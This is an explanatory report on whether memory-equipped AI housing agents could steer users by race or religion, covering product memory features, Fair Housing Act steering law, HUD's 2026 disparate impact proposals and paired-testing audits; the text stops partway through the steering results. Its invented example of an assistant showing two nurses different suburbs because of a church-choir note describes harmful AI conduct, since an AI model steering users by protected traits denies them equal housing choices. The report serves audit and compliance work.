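# Could AI housing agents that know their users reproduce illegal steering, and how would audits detect it?

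## What is a housing agent that knows its user, and where could steering enter?

A housing agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that searches, ranks or recommends homes for a user. Property websites and AI companies released many such systems in the United States in 2025 and 2026, and some systems keep a record of what they learn about each user. American law forbids steering, which is directing home seekers with equivalent needs to different areas because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Investigators have repeatedly caught real estate agents doing it. Software that knows its users might also steer them, perhaps without anyone intending it, and an audit would need a way to detect this.

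In an invented example, two people ask the same assistant for a two-bedroom home near good schools for at most $350,000. Two suburbs fit, and they are equal in price, school ratings and commute. Most residents of Eastfield are Black, and most residents of Northgate are white. The assistant has notes on both users from earlier conversations. Both are nurses with one child and a dog. The notes differ only in one line: one user sings in the choir of an African Methodist Episcopal church, a historically Black denomination, and the other sings in the choir of a Lutheran church. Neither mentioned church when asking for a home. If the assistant shows the first user mostly homes in Eastfield and the second mostly homes in Northgate because of the choir line, it has steered them.

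The words "equivalent needs" matter here. Had the first user asked to live within walking distance of her church, her needs would differ from the other user's, and a different list of homes would be an ordinary search result. The difficulty with an assistant that knows its user is that it can treat a fact about her life as a housing preference she never expressed. (What a court would require beyond this, including whether anyone has to intend the result, is a separate matter.)

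### How an agent comes to know its user

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. It answers using its training and its context, which is all the text it receives at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, any search results and any stored facts about the user. The model has no access to earlier conversations unless the product built around it saves information from them and adds it to the context. An agent is a model that can also act, for example by running a search, reading the results and choosing the next step. CoStar Group's *OpenAI Features Apartments.com in GPT-6 Astra Apartment-Hunting Demo* (2026) describes an Apartments.com app inside ChatGPT that lets a renter get a shortlist of units, message a property manager and book a tour without leaving the conversation.

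A stored profile, often called "memory", is the set of facts a product saves about a user. An agent is persona-conditioned when its context contains the user's traits, history or values, so its answers can depend on them.

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how such a profile is built. Most simply, ChatGPT saves a fact when a user tells it to remember something, such as a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, in use since April 2025, that also goes through many past conversations and writes a running summary of the user. It picks up things people mention in passing, including what OpenAI calls implicit preferences. A person who once wrote that she lives near San Francisco will get local suggestions for that area. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as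 other sources, and notes that the product may use the name on the account when it is relevant. A name can therefore reach the context even if the user never typed it in a conversation.

Users see only part of this. The summary that ChatGPT shows them can omit details, and the "Sources" that may appear under a personalized answer may not show every factor that shaped it. ChatGPT selects which stored information is relevant to each request, and the help page gives no rule for how it does so. The choir line in the first user's profile might never be used when she looks for a home, or it might be used every time, and she has no reliable way to find out.

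The federal Fair Housing Act names seven protected characteristics: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (roughly, having children at home) and national origin. An identity cue is anything in the context that signals membership in a group defined by one of these characteristics. Some cues are explicit, as when a user writes that she is Black. Many are proxies, which are other facts that correlate with a protected characteristic. Names, dialects and previous addresses are proxies for race or national origin to some degree. The choir line states a religion outright and is also a strong proxy for race, and it would remain one even if the "race" field were removed from the user's profile.

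### Four stages at which the profile can change the result

A housing agent answers a request by turning it into a search, retrieving listings, ranking them and describing them. The user's profile can affect each stage.

Steering could enter when the agent **turns the request into a search**. A listing database can't look up "near good schools", so the agent has to choose places, and it can choose different ones for different people. It might search for homes in Eastfield for the first user and in Northgate for the second. OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a search query, though its example is a restaurant search rather than a housing search.

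The room for steering depends on the request. In written testimony to Congress, Stevens (2025) of Zillow gave a sample query for two-bedroom homes for sale in Little Rock under $200,000. That fixes the city, size and price, but not the neighborhood. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026) describes a much broader request. JoAnne Kim told ChatGPT that she and her husband wanted a quiet, walkable, dog-friendly place in Pennsylvania with good transit and "a strong sense of community". ChatGPT suggested Ardmore, Bryn Mawr and Chestnut Hill, and the couple moved to Ardmore. Nothing in the report suggests steering. But the model narrowed a whole state to three places before the couple asked it for any apartment buildings, and a phrase like "sense of community" leaves a lot to interpretation. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in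 *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, conclude from tests on seven models that a model may interpret the same housing preference differently depending on the user's race.

In OpenAI's own demonstration of memory, ChatGPT recommends different neighborhoods when it has a profile of the user. The user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT plans a day around Chinatown, Kampong Glam and Little India. With a profile that mentions wildlife photography, air conditioning and quiet dinners, but nothing about neighborhoods, it drops Kampong Glam, advises against a packed day that includes Little India, and picks Joo Chiat and Katong as the best neighborhood walk. The change is harmless and probably what the traveler wants. Some of it may also be chance, since the demonstration compares only one answer with memory to one without.

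**Retrieving listings.** Two identical queries can return different homes if the listing service receives other information with them. Suppose the choir line is sent with the first user's search, and the service looks for listings whose text resembles everything it received. Homes advertised as close to an AME church would come up for her but not for the second user. Location can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks the Zillow app for houses nearby, and the app chooses the area using an approximate location based on the user's internet address. In a segregated city, a user's location when she searches is a proxy for race.

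Sometimes the user's own request introduces the proxy. One renter in the Inquirer's report, new to Philadelphia, had Anthropic's Claude compare its suburbs with towns he knew around Minneapolis. The request is sensible, but if many people ask for somewhere like the place they come from, and the model matches places partly by who lives in them, the answers will tend to reproduce the segregation of the places they left.

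Homes left out at these early stages are hard to recover later. If the first user's search never covers Northgate, she will not see a home there, even if every later step is even-handed.

**Ranking.** Suppose both users' searches return the same twenty homes, ten in each suburb, but the agent shows each user only five. If four of the first user's five are in Eastfield and only one of the second user's is, their searches differ in practice, even though the agent found the same homes for both. Zillow states that homes in the ChatGPT app appear in the same order as on its own site. That would keep ChatGPT's memory out of the initial ordering, but it leaves open how far Zillow's own ordering responds to the user. It also does not cover what happens when a user asks ChatGPT which of the homes would suit her best.

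**Describing.** The agent can show both users the same homes but describe them differently. For the same house in Northgate, the second user reads about highly rated schools, while the first reads that the area is quiet but that she may find it "less of a fit". The problem would be telling only one of them about the schools. In a letter from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) on crime data and school quality, Trainor states that real estate agents do not break the law merely by discussing either.

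This stage has the best-documented safeguard. In the Zillow app, ChatGPT writes the neighborhood descriptions, and Zillow runs each one through its Fair Housing Classifier to remove text that, for example, presents an area as "perfect for" a protected group. The company also tells ChatGPT not to answer requests such as one for "predominantly Hispanic areas", and its staff test the system with hundreds of awkward conversations. Zillow concedes that something could still get through. A more basic limit is that the filter checks one text at a time. A description that mentions "highly rated schools" is unobjectionable on its own, as is one that leaves the schools out, so the discrimination appears only when the descriptions given to two users are compared. Zillow does not mention making such comparisons in its account of its testing.

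### What the products of late 2026 do with user data

Several listing sites now run inside ChatGPT. Zillow launched its app there in October 2025 and Realtor.com followed in 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *Home Search Moved Into ChatGPT* (2026). The rental site Zumper launched its app in February 2026, and Apartments.com launched one in August.

It is unclear what these apps learn about a user, because OpenAI and Zillow describe it differently. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if memory is on, relevant memories "when permitted". It may also receive the user's language settings and approximate location, down to a postal code where one is available. Zillow, in a page for real estate professionals, says that it receives only "limited context" for a housing query and that OpenAI shares no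 personal information with it. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI is describing apps in general and adds that not every app receives the same information. But Zillow also says it receives context on why ChatGPT made a particular request, and that context can contain an identity cue. And if ChatGPT has already used the user's profile to choose a suburb, it makes little difference whether Zillow receives the profile.

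The property sites have also built their own assistants. Zillow (2026) announced its AI mode in March as a limited test. It adapts to each user's activity and remembers preferences across sessions, and Zillow applies its classifier there to both questions and answers. Realtor.com's RealAssist, built with Google's Gemini model and also released as a test version, remembers a buyer's budget and priorities. Inman (2026) reports that buyers can delete their chat history and start again. *Realtor.com Launches RealAssist AI* (2026) includes sample questions that show what such a memory will hold. One user asks the assistant to map a morning that begins with dropping the kids at elementary school, and another asks about street lighting because her children get off the bus after dark. Ordinary questions like these put familial status, a protected characteristic, into the assistant's context. Realtor.com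 mentions guardrails "intended to promote compliance" with fair housing standards but does not explain how they work.

On the rental side, Apartments.com and RentCafe introduced conversational search during 2026. According to *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026), an overview of the field on the blog SmarterArticles, Zumper's older assistant, Zoe, answers questions from the text of a listing. That description doesn't cover what information Zoe keeps about the renter.

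Landlords' leasing assistants differ because they work for the landlord. EliseAI, which supplies one such system, says it reaches roughly one in six American apartments. *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo* (Russo, 2026) reports that the company's newer agent, Apollo, handles everything from a first inquiry to a repair order. The newsletter Forney's Findings quotes a notice informing renters that replies may be AI-generated and that a third party collects and records their emails. An assistant for one building has little scope to send people to different neighborhoods, but it could still encourage some applicants and discourage others. Where a landlord owns many buildings, it could also suggest different ones to different applicants.

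Housing platforms can also share user data with human real estate agents. Zillow Pro, a membership for these agents, gives them real-time information about what their clients do on the site, according to HousingWire's *Zillow launches Zillow Pro membership to turn consumer insights into agent leads* (2026).

It is uncertain how many people rely on these tools. Zumper's survey found that 9.8% of renters used AI tools in their search in 2025, up from 4.4% a year earlier. Realtor.com reports that 82% of Americans use AI for "real estate insights", but that is a much looser question. Bishop (2026) reports in *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents* that Zillow's chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, expects most people not to want AI agents doing their house hunting. He may be right, but Zillow has a financial interest in the matter because it earns most of its money by connecting shoppers with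 real estate agents and with its mortgage business.

The companies' own documents support much of the two nurses' example. Profiles persist between sessions, they can contain sensitive facts that a user has shared, and ChatGPT can use them to write searches. The other steps in the example are assumptions. Neither Zillow nor Realtor.com describes recording race or religion in its assistant's memory, and no company has published how often a line like the one about the choir enters the context of a housing request. Only experiments can show whether it would then change the recommendation.

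## When is steering illegal, and does intent matter?

Under the Fair Housing Act, whether steering requires intent depends on the legal claim. A disparate treatment claim alleges that a real estate agent treated someone differently because of a protected characteristic, and it requires intent, though not ill will. A disparate impact claim alleges that an agent's neutral practice had an unjustified unequal effect, whatever the agent intended. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to abandon disparate impact, but the Supreme Court decision that allows such claims in housing still stands, and the attorneys general of 14 states have said they will keep enforcing the law against both kinds of discrimination.

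### The statute and the four examples

The Act never uses the word "steering", as HUD (2026) points out in its April 24 letter on crime data and school quality. The prohibition comes from two provisions. Section 804(a) makes it illegal to refuse to negotiate over a home, or to make it unavailable, "because of race", among other characteristics. Section 804(c) prohibits any statement about a sale or rental that indicates a preference based on race. In the earlier example of two invented suburbs, Eastfield is mostly Black and Northgate is mostly white. A broker who never tells a Black client about the homes for sale in Northgate has arguably made them unavailable to her, even though he hasn't refused her anything. If he tells her that Northgate is really a white area, he may also have violated 804(c).

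HUD's regulation on steering, 24 CFR 100.70, is more specific. It covers anyone who restricts a person's choices "by word or conduct" while that person is looking for, negotiating, buying or renting a home, and who does so because of any of the seven protected characteristics. An attempt is enough. A client who ignores her broker's hints and buys in Northgate anyway may still have a complaint. The regulation then gives four examples, which HUD quotes as they apply to race:

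1. Discouraging someone from viewing, buying or renting a home because of race, including the race of the people who live nearby. A broker does this if he tells a white couple not to bother with a house in Eastfield because of who lives on the street.
2. Discouraging someone, because of race, by exaggerating drawbacks or by failing to mention the good features of a home or its neighborhood. Suppose a broker shows two families the same house in Northgate. He tells the white family about the new library and the Black family about the traffic. Everything he says is true, but because of race he has kept the library from one of them.
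3. Telling a buyer that, because of race, she would not be "comfortable or compatible" with the residents. A broker who warns a Black client that she might feel lonely in Northgate may mean it kindly, but the regulation makes no exception for kindness.
4. Assigning someone to a particular section of a community because of race. The manager of a large apartment complex does this if she has vacancies everywhere but offers Black applicants only the buildings beside the highway.

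None of the four requires a refusal. The broker with the library never lied or turned anyone away, and neither family could have known from its own visit that anything was wrong.

### What the courts have said

The usual definition of steering comes from a dispute in Bellwood, a Chicago suburb. In 1975 the village, five residents and a fair housing group called the Leadership Council accused two brokers of steering. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, they alleged that the brokers were sending Black buyers to one 12-by-13-block area whose racial makeup was already changing. In *Gladstone Realtors v. Village of Bellwood* (1979), the Supreme Court described steering as sending buyers who are "interested in equivalent properties" to different areas on the basis of race. The Court was deciding who could sue, so it used the definition to describe the accusation and didn't need to say how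 a plaintiff would prove it.

Much of a broker's job is following different requests from different clients, and the words "interested in equivalent properties" allow this. Urbance (2026), general counsel of the Illinois Realtors, explains in *Our Response to HUD's Fair Housing Letter on School and Crime Information* that an agent must follow the client's lawful instructions, which do not include instructions to discriminate.

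A client who wants to choose a neighborhood by the race of its residents is a harder case. The Code of Ethics of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the largest trade body for agents, limits the agent's part in that choice to some extent by forbidding members to offer racial, ethnic or religious information about an area. If the broker instead only guesses that a Black client would rather live in Eastfield, he can't defend himself by pointing to her wishes, because she never expressed any.

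Intent became an issue in Ohio. A group called Heights Community Congress had monitored the firm Hilltop Realty since 1973. In the Northern District of Ohio's *Heights Community Congress v. Hilltop Realty, Inc* (1983), it accused the firm and several people who worked there of steering by race, along with racial remarks, racial disparities in financing and racially inconsistent advertising. HUD relies on the decision for two points. The first is that courts look for the "requisite intent" when they assess a steering claim. The other is that answering a home seeker's questions helpfully is essential to selling real estate. (An appeals court reversed part of the decision in 1985, but HUD states that it upheld the parts that matter here.)

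Brokers have to talk about places, and the same sentence can be innocent or illegal. "The schools there are weak" may be an honest answer to a question. If a broker says it only to white clients, and only about Eastfield, a Black suburb, it looks more like an attempt to keep them out. Requiring intent gives a court a way to distinguish the two cases.

A decade after *Gladstone*, Bellwood was in court again, against a brokerage called Raj Realty, its owner Chandra Dwivedi and two employees. A jury awarded $12,000 in compensatory damages, and the defendants appealed. Posner (1990) wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi*. In the passage that HUD quotes, he reasons that steering implies treating people of different races differently. A broker determined to send every customer to the same neighborhood, however pushy, would not be guilty of steering, because he would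 be treating the races alike.

HUD extends this to brokers who direct all their clients toward areas with little crime and good schools. That seems right, but equal treatment of clients doesn't settle every case. A broker might warn all his clients, Black and white, away from Eastfield because its residents are Black. Comparing how he treats Black and white clients would not expose him, because he treats them the same. Yet the regulation's first example covers discouraging any person from a home because of the race of the people in the neighborhood, and HUD itself accepts that a broker may not direct clients according to a neighborhood's racial makeup.

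### HUD's letter and the meaning of intent

HUD wrote the April letter in response to the industry's growing reluctance over several years to discuss neighborhoods. In late 2021 Realtor.com removed all crime data from its site. Redfin argued that no real estate site should show such data, and Trulia removed its own a week later. The change of policy was no surprise, because HUD's future secretary, Scott Turner, had already said at his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025 that hiding crime from a potential buyer or renter was wrong (Meenan, 2026, *HUD Delivers Rebuke to NAR on School and Crime Data Sharing*).

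HUD argues that a broker who truthfully answers questions about schools, and does so for clients of every race, isn't steering. The regulation prohibits discouraging people "because of" race, which HUD interprets to mean that race must play some role in the broker's thinking. HUD adds that a ban on discussing schools or crime would raise serious First Amendment problems, and that brokers' duty of loyalty to their clients includes giving them relevant information unrelated to race.

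The middle step comes from Justice Samuel Alito's 2024 concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't bind lower courts. Still, few people would dispute that disparate treatment requires some kind of intent, and HUD's own definition requires only that race play "some role" in the broker's thinking. Under that definition, a broker who likes all his clients but sends the Black ones to Eastfield because he assumes they would be happier there has acted because of race, even if he wishes no one harm and thinks he is doing nothing wrong.

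The definition leaves out the broker whose results differ by race although race never entered his thinking. Perhaps he starts every search near the client's present address, and his city is segregated. (Whether software can meet a test about someone's thinking at all is a separate question.)

HUD applies the intent requirement to both provisions of the Act. Its argument is weaker for 804(c), because liability under that provision depends on what a statement indicates. A remark can indicate a racial preference to the client who hears it, regardless of what the broker intended.

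HUD also tells the state and local agencies it funds through its enforcement program not to find discrimination where a professional gave school and crime data "in an equal and consistent manner" or truthfully answered nonracial questions. It tells private fair housing groups not to spend federal grants on complaints about such conduct. Neither instruction protects a broker who brings up crime with some clients and not with others. HUD says that treating clients differently because of race remains illegal, and the law firm Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition* makes the same point.

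In its reply, *HUD Issues Dear Colleague Letter on School and Crime Data*, the National Association of Realtors (NAR) said it mostly agreed. It states that buyers should have accurate data on schools and crime, and that since the 1980s it has encouraged members to share facts from reliable third parties. It defends its warnings about opinion and hearsay, both of which plaintiffs have cited in many cases as evidence of intentional steering. In separate advice to members, NAR recommends sharing the same kind of neighborhood information with every client and notes that courts have sometimes treated "racially-coded comments" about crime and schools as evidence of intent.

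NAR also maintains that its guidance has been consistent for decades. That may be true of its handbooks, but it is not true of its articles. *HUD Says NAR's 'Misguided Advice' on Crime and School Data Leaves Homebuyers in the Dark*, published by the trade site NowBAM, quotes a correction that now appears on one of them. HUD's complaint had a basis, because the original article had wrongly told readers that the Act and the Code of Ethics prohibit agents from discussing crime data or school quality.

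HUD and NAR still disagree, but on a fairly narrow point. Suppose a buyer asks whether the local elementary school is good. A 2023 NAR article advised agents to refer her to the school district's website, and HUD calls that "misguided advice". Under NAR's present position, the agent could give her published test scores but should avoid giving a personal opinion. HUD wants agents to answer such questions truthfully and doesn't draw the same line between facts and opinions. NAR's caution makes sense as a practical matter, because an agent can give every client the same table of scores but would find it harder to keep his impressions of a school consistent across clients. Urbance says the letter effectively doesn't change how professionals should talk to clients.

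HUD blames fair housing groups for some of the industry's reluctance. It singles out the National Fair Housing Alliance, a consortium of more than 200 private organizations, for *Fair Housing Solutions* (Cloud, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019). According to HUD, the paper tells real estate professionals to avoid "crime and school data reports", and companies follow such advice because the groups that give it also bring lawsuits. HUD traces the industry's advice to the theory of disparate impact, the issue on which the Alliance and HUD have clashed most directly in 2026.

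### Liability without intent

Disparate impact lets a plaintiff challenge a rule that applies to everyone but harms one group more than others. States have used it against zoning ordinances, occupancy limits, no-pet policies and English-only policies, according to the Illinois Attorney General. A limit of two people per apartment, for example, applies to every applicant but keeps out many families with children.

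In 2013, HUD adopted a regulation that sets a three-step test for such claims. Suppose the broker who starts every search near the client's present address does so because his firm requires it. The plaintiff must first prove that the rule causes a discriminatory effect, for instance that it keeps Black clients from seeing homes in Northgate. The firm must then prove that the rule is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory purpose. It might argue that its brokers know the streets around their own offices best. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the purpose with less discriminatory effect, such as asking all clients where they would like to live and bringing in a colleague who knows the area.

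The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the Act, but it also limited those claims. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that a plaintiff has to show a strong causal connection between the policy and the unequal effect. In the example, showing that Black clients saw fewer homes in Northgate would not be enough, because prices or the clients' own requests might explain the gap. The plaintiff would have to trace the gap to the firm's rule.

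HUD revised its regulation in 2020, under the first Trump administration, to reflect its reading of the decision. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD reinstated the 2013 rule.

President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025 changed the government's position, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's main objection is that such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That is hard to reconcile with the housing test, under which a difference in outcomes doesn't establish liability unless the plaintiff proves what caused it, and even then the defendant can justify the practice.

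On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact regulation. It argues that courts should decide how disparate impact claims work, but it doesn't claim that the Act forbids them, which would contradict the Supreme Court. HUD says the regulation is out of date because case law keeps developing. It also says the regulation carries less weight since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, after which judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD concludes that the repeal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. It allowed 30 days for comments instead of the usual 60, partly because it had already received about 56,000 comments on its 2019 and 2021 proposals.

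The proposal also matters for steering. A sentence in section 100.5(b) of HUD's regulations currently allows a plaintiff to establish the kinds of discrimination illustrated in part 100, including the four steering examples, by showing a practice's effect, even without discriminatory intent. In its April letter, HUD cites its own regulations as making clear that steering requires intent, but it doesn't mention this sentence, which it had proposed to delete three months earlier. The steering examples contain the words "because of race", which HUD could cite in reply, but the Act uses the same words and the Supreme Court still held that it allows claims based on effect. HUD's position is therefore well supported on disparate treatment but weaker where it treats steering as intentional discrimination only.

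The fair housing groups object that HUD is discarding a tool that people need. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *174 National, State, and Local Organizations Demand HUD Preserves Key Rule* (2026) announces that the Alliance led a coalition of 174 organizations in asking HUD to stop. Several state attorneys general also filed objections, arguing that removing the rule would leave state agencies with more of the job of explaining the law and falsely suggest that some unlawful discrimination is now acceptable. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Opposes Federal Attack on Key Fair Housing Protection* (2026) adds that people can violate civil rights without openly showing bias.

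Lehman's account of the practical effect is the most useful reply to HUD's claim that nothing would change. Without a common federal test, courts would rely more on the precedents of their own region, so the same policy could be legal in one state and illegal in another. Cases would take longer and cost more to bring, and lawyers might turn away clients who can't pay. HUD is right that the underlying right would formally survive, but renters who can't find a lawyer would struggle to enforce it.

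A supplement by HUD (2026), scheduled for publication on August 10, would widen the proposal by also removing disparate impact from HUD's rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers recipients of federal money. HUD's legal argument is stronger here, because the Supreme Court has read Title VI itself to prohibit only intentional discrimination. HUD also argues that to avoid liability for unintended disparities, an organization has to analyze its results by race and may then adjust them by race, which the Constitution generally forbids.

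If courts accepted that objection in full, it could also threaten disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, despite the 2015 decision. But an organization that finds a disparity can often respond without classifying anyone by race. The hypothetical firm, for example, could drop its rule about present addresses, and do so for everybody.

The supplement reopened comments for 60 days, until early October, but only on the new material. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. HUD had only proposed removing the disparate impact rule when Urbance wrote in May that it "has been set aside for now", and HUD still described the repeal as a proposal in August.

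### What remains in force

Congress has not changed sections 804(a) and 804(c), and HUD's proposals would leave the steering regulation and its four examples in place. Disparate treatment remains illegal everywhere in the United States. The 2015 decision also remains binding, so a plaintiff could bring a disparate impact claim under the Act even after a repeal. (Federal credit regulators have already gone further and removed disparate impact from their main lending rule.)

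If, as HUD argues, courts owe no deference to its 2013 regulation, they also owe none to its 2026 letter on steering. A judge may find the letter persuasive but has to decide independently what the Act means. The letter most immediately affects the agencies and groups that depend on HUD's money.

States have their own laws. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, Illinois, New York and Washington, restated in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that civil rights laws prohibit both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact, and that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute. They defend disparate impact partly because it can catch well-disguised intentional discrimination and unconscious prejudice. Both are possible in steering, where the broker controls what the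 client sees and may sincerely believe he is helping.

The guidance explains how these officials read existing law and creates no new rights. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) presents it as a reminder to residents and businesses. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) welcomes it and notes that it covers housing and lending. Protection outside the 14 states depends on each state's own law. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade group for lenders, reports that New Jersey, which did not sign the guidance, has moved to preserve or strengthen disparate impact in lending, while a similar effort stalled in Delaware, which did sign.

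Some states also prohibit housing discrimination based on sexual orientation, gender identity, source of income or criminal record, which the federal Act does not list. An agent who directs renters with housing vouchers away from certain buildings might break a state law on source of income even if no federal claim is available.

HUD has tried to influence state enforcement through funding. In a lawsuit summarized by the law firm Orrick (2026), states accuse HUD of threatening to decertify agencies that enforce these broader protections and of barring agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims. The states argue that the federal Act sets a minimum that they may exceed. The Washington State Attorney General's *Washington victorious over HUD's attack on fair housing protections* reports that Washington and other states have won relief from conditions HUD tried to place on their enforcement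 money. For Washington, that money has recently ranged from about $180,000 to $365,000 a year.

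## How did paired tests catch human agents steering?

A paired test sends two home seekers, matched except for one protected characteristic, to the same provider and compares how the provider treats them. It is well suited to detecting steering because a buyer sees only the homes her own broker shows her. Community groups and scholars began running such tests together in the 1950s, and HUD has since sponsored four national studies, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012.

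### One test from start to finish

The procedure is easiest to follow in the 2000 study, which Turner, Ross and colleagues describe in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (2002). Each test started with a property ad. Staff at the Urban Institute, which ran the study, drew a random sample of ads from Sunday newspapers in each metropolitan area. They left out luxury properties, mobile homes, homes for sale by owner and others that would have been awkward to test. Suppose one ad was for a three-bedroom house in Northgate at $200,000.

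A coordinator at a local fair housing group then assigned a Black tester and a white tester to the ad. She gave each a profile with a household, job, income, savings, debts, credit record and reason for moving. The profiles were nearly equal, and both testers could afford the house. Oh and Yinger note in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (2015) that the minority tester in the national studies always had a slightly higher income, so a broker could hardly blame worse service on money.

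The coordinator briefed each tester alone and provided a script. A random draw had already decided who would visit first, which matters because a home can sell between the two visits. Each tester phoned for an appointment without mentioning the advertised house or giving any financial details. At the office, each asked about that house and then about similar ones, and tried to see as many as possible. The testers expressed no other preferences, so anything else the broker suggested was his own idea of what would suit that client.

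After the visit, each tester filled in a form with facts such as which homes the broker had mentioned or shown, their locations and prices, and any help he had offered with a mortgage. The two testers never discussed their visits with each other, and neither had to decide whether the broker had been fair. Analysts compared the forms and looked up the neighborhoods in census data. If the white tester was given five addresses in Northgate, and the Black tester was given two there and three in Eastfield, a less white area, the analysts recorded that the white tester had been offered homes in whiter areas.

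### Gross and net differences

A single pair like that proves little, because brokers forget listings and have bad days. Researchers run many pairs and count how often each tester did better. The gross difference is the share of pairs in which one side, usually the white tester, did better. The net difference is that share minus the share in which the other side did better. The table shows both measures for three invented markets with 100 pairs each, where doing better means seeing more homes.

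| Invented market | White tester favored | Black tester favored | Treated alike | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased: brokers tend to favor white clients, and chance plays a part | 35 | 20 | 45 | 35% | 15 points |
| Careless: brokers are fair but forgetful | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 0 |
| Sorted: brokers in Northgate favor white clients, brokers in Eastfield favor Black clients | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 0 |

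In the careless market, the gross difference is 25% even though nobody discriminates. Gross figures contain this error wherever treatment varies by chance. Subtracting the pairs in which the other tester was treated better removes the error, provided that chance favors both testers equally often.

In the sorted market, race decides the outcome in half of all visits and keeps both suburbs segregated, but the two kinds of favoritism cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Turner and colleagues therefore treat the gross measure as roughly an upper bound on systematic discrimination and the net measure as a lower bound.

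The gap between the bounds can be wide. In the 2012 sales tests, brokers favored the white tester in 40.7% of visits and the Black tester in 30.9%, on an overall measure of treatment. The estimated rate of discrimination is about two visits in five using the gross figure, or about one in ten using the net figure of 9.8 points.

With two testers, the careless market and the sorted one produce identical rows in the table, so nobody can tell them apart. A third tester makes this possible. Suppose two white testers and one Black tester all ask about the same home. Race can't explain a difference between the two white testers, so their results measure chance. Brokers in the careless market would treat those two differently in 50 cases out of 100, as often as they do a white and a Black tester, while brokers in the sorted market would always treat them alike. A real market would probably fall somewhere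 between, and analysts could then subtract the chance differences from each side separately instead of subtracting one side from the other. The annexes to *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* include preliminary results from such "triad" tests in two metropolitan areas.

In *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, HUD's researchers (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) gave more weight to net differences and less to gross differences than earlier teams had, because 25 years of analysis suggested that gross differences reflected a lot of random variation.

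In a sorted market, differences in treatment cancel out across brokers when analysts count homes, but not when they compare the racial makeup of the areas. A broker who sends white clients to Northgate and a broker who sends Black clients to Eastfield both shift that comparison in the same direction. A net difference is therefore a more reliable measure of racial steering than of discrimination in general.

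### Four national studies

The table gives each study's size and three of its net results for Black and white testers, as reported in Oh and Yinger's review. The first two result columns cover the most blatant treatment, in which the broker or landlord told only one of the two testers that the advertised home was available.

| Study | Tests | Metropolitan areas | Groups compared with white testers | Rentals: only one told home was available | Sales: only one told home was available | Sales: one inspected more homes |
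|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3,264 | 40 | Black | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| 1989 | 3,800 | 25 | Black, Hispanic | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| 2000 | 4,600 | 23 | Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 2012 | 8,047 | 28 | Black, Hispanic, Asian | 0 | −1 | 9 |

(Results are net differences in percentage points. A positive number means that white testers did better.)

Outright refusal has almost vanished from these tests, but the gap in the number of homes that buyers inspect has barely changed in 35 years. By 2012 a well-qualified Black buyer could nearly always get an appointment and hear about at least one home. Over the whole process, though, Black buyers heard of 17% fewer homes than their white partners and saw 17.7% fewer. Asian buyers heard of 15.5% fewer and saw 18.8% fewer. Hispanic buyers did about as well as white buyers, but Hispanic renters heard of 12.5% fewer apartments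 than white renters.

The trend is only approximate, because the methods changed. In 1977 the testers didn't ask for the advertised home. Black testers always went first in rental tests, and white testers always went first in sales tests. If going first helps, the 1977 figures understate discrimination in rentals and overstate it in sales. The 2000 study followed the 1989 methods closely and drew its national estimates from 20 metropolitan areas. The 2012 study used online listings instead of the Sunday paper, and testers could make appointments by email.

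The 2012 team also checked how easily a provider could tell a tester's race. Coders read each tester's name, listened to a recording of the tester's voice and, in a second round, looked at a photograph. Black and Asian renters whose race coders could readily identify from name and speech were significantly more likely to be refused an appointment than minority testers whom coders took for white. A name or voice could therefore change how a provider responded even before a meeting.

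### How researchers measured steering

HUD first measured steering in 1989. Visiting dozens of houses would have taken too long, so testers asked for the addresses of homes they might visit later or drive past. Researchers then compared the census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) of the addresses that the two testers in each pair received. The table shows the results for homes that brokers recommended to Black and white buyers.

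| Study | White tester's homes in whiter tracts | Black tester's homes in whiter tracts | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 6% | 12% | −6 |
| 2000 | 16% | 12% | 4 |
| 2012 | 25% | 17% | 8 |

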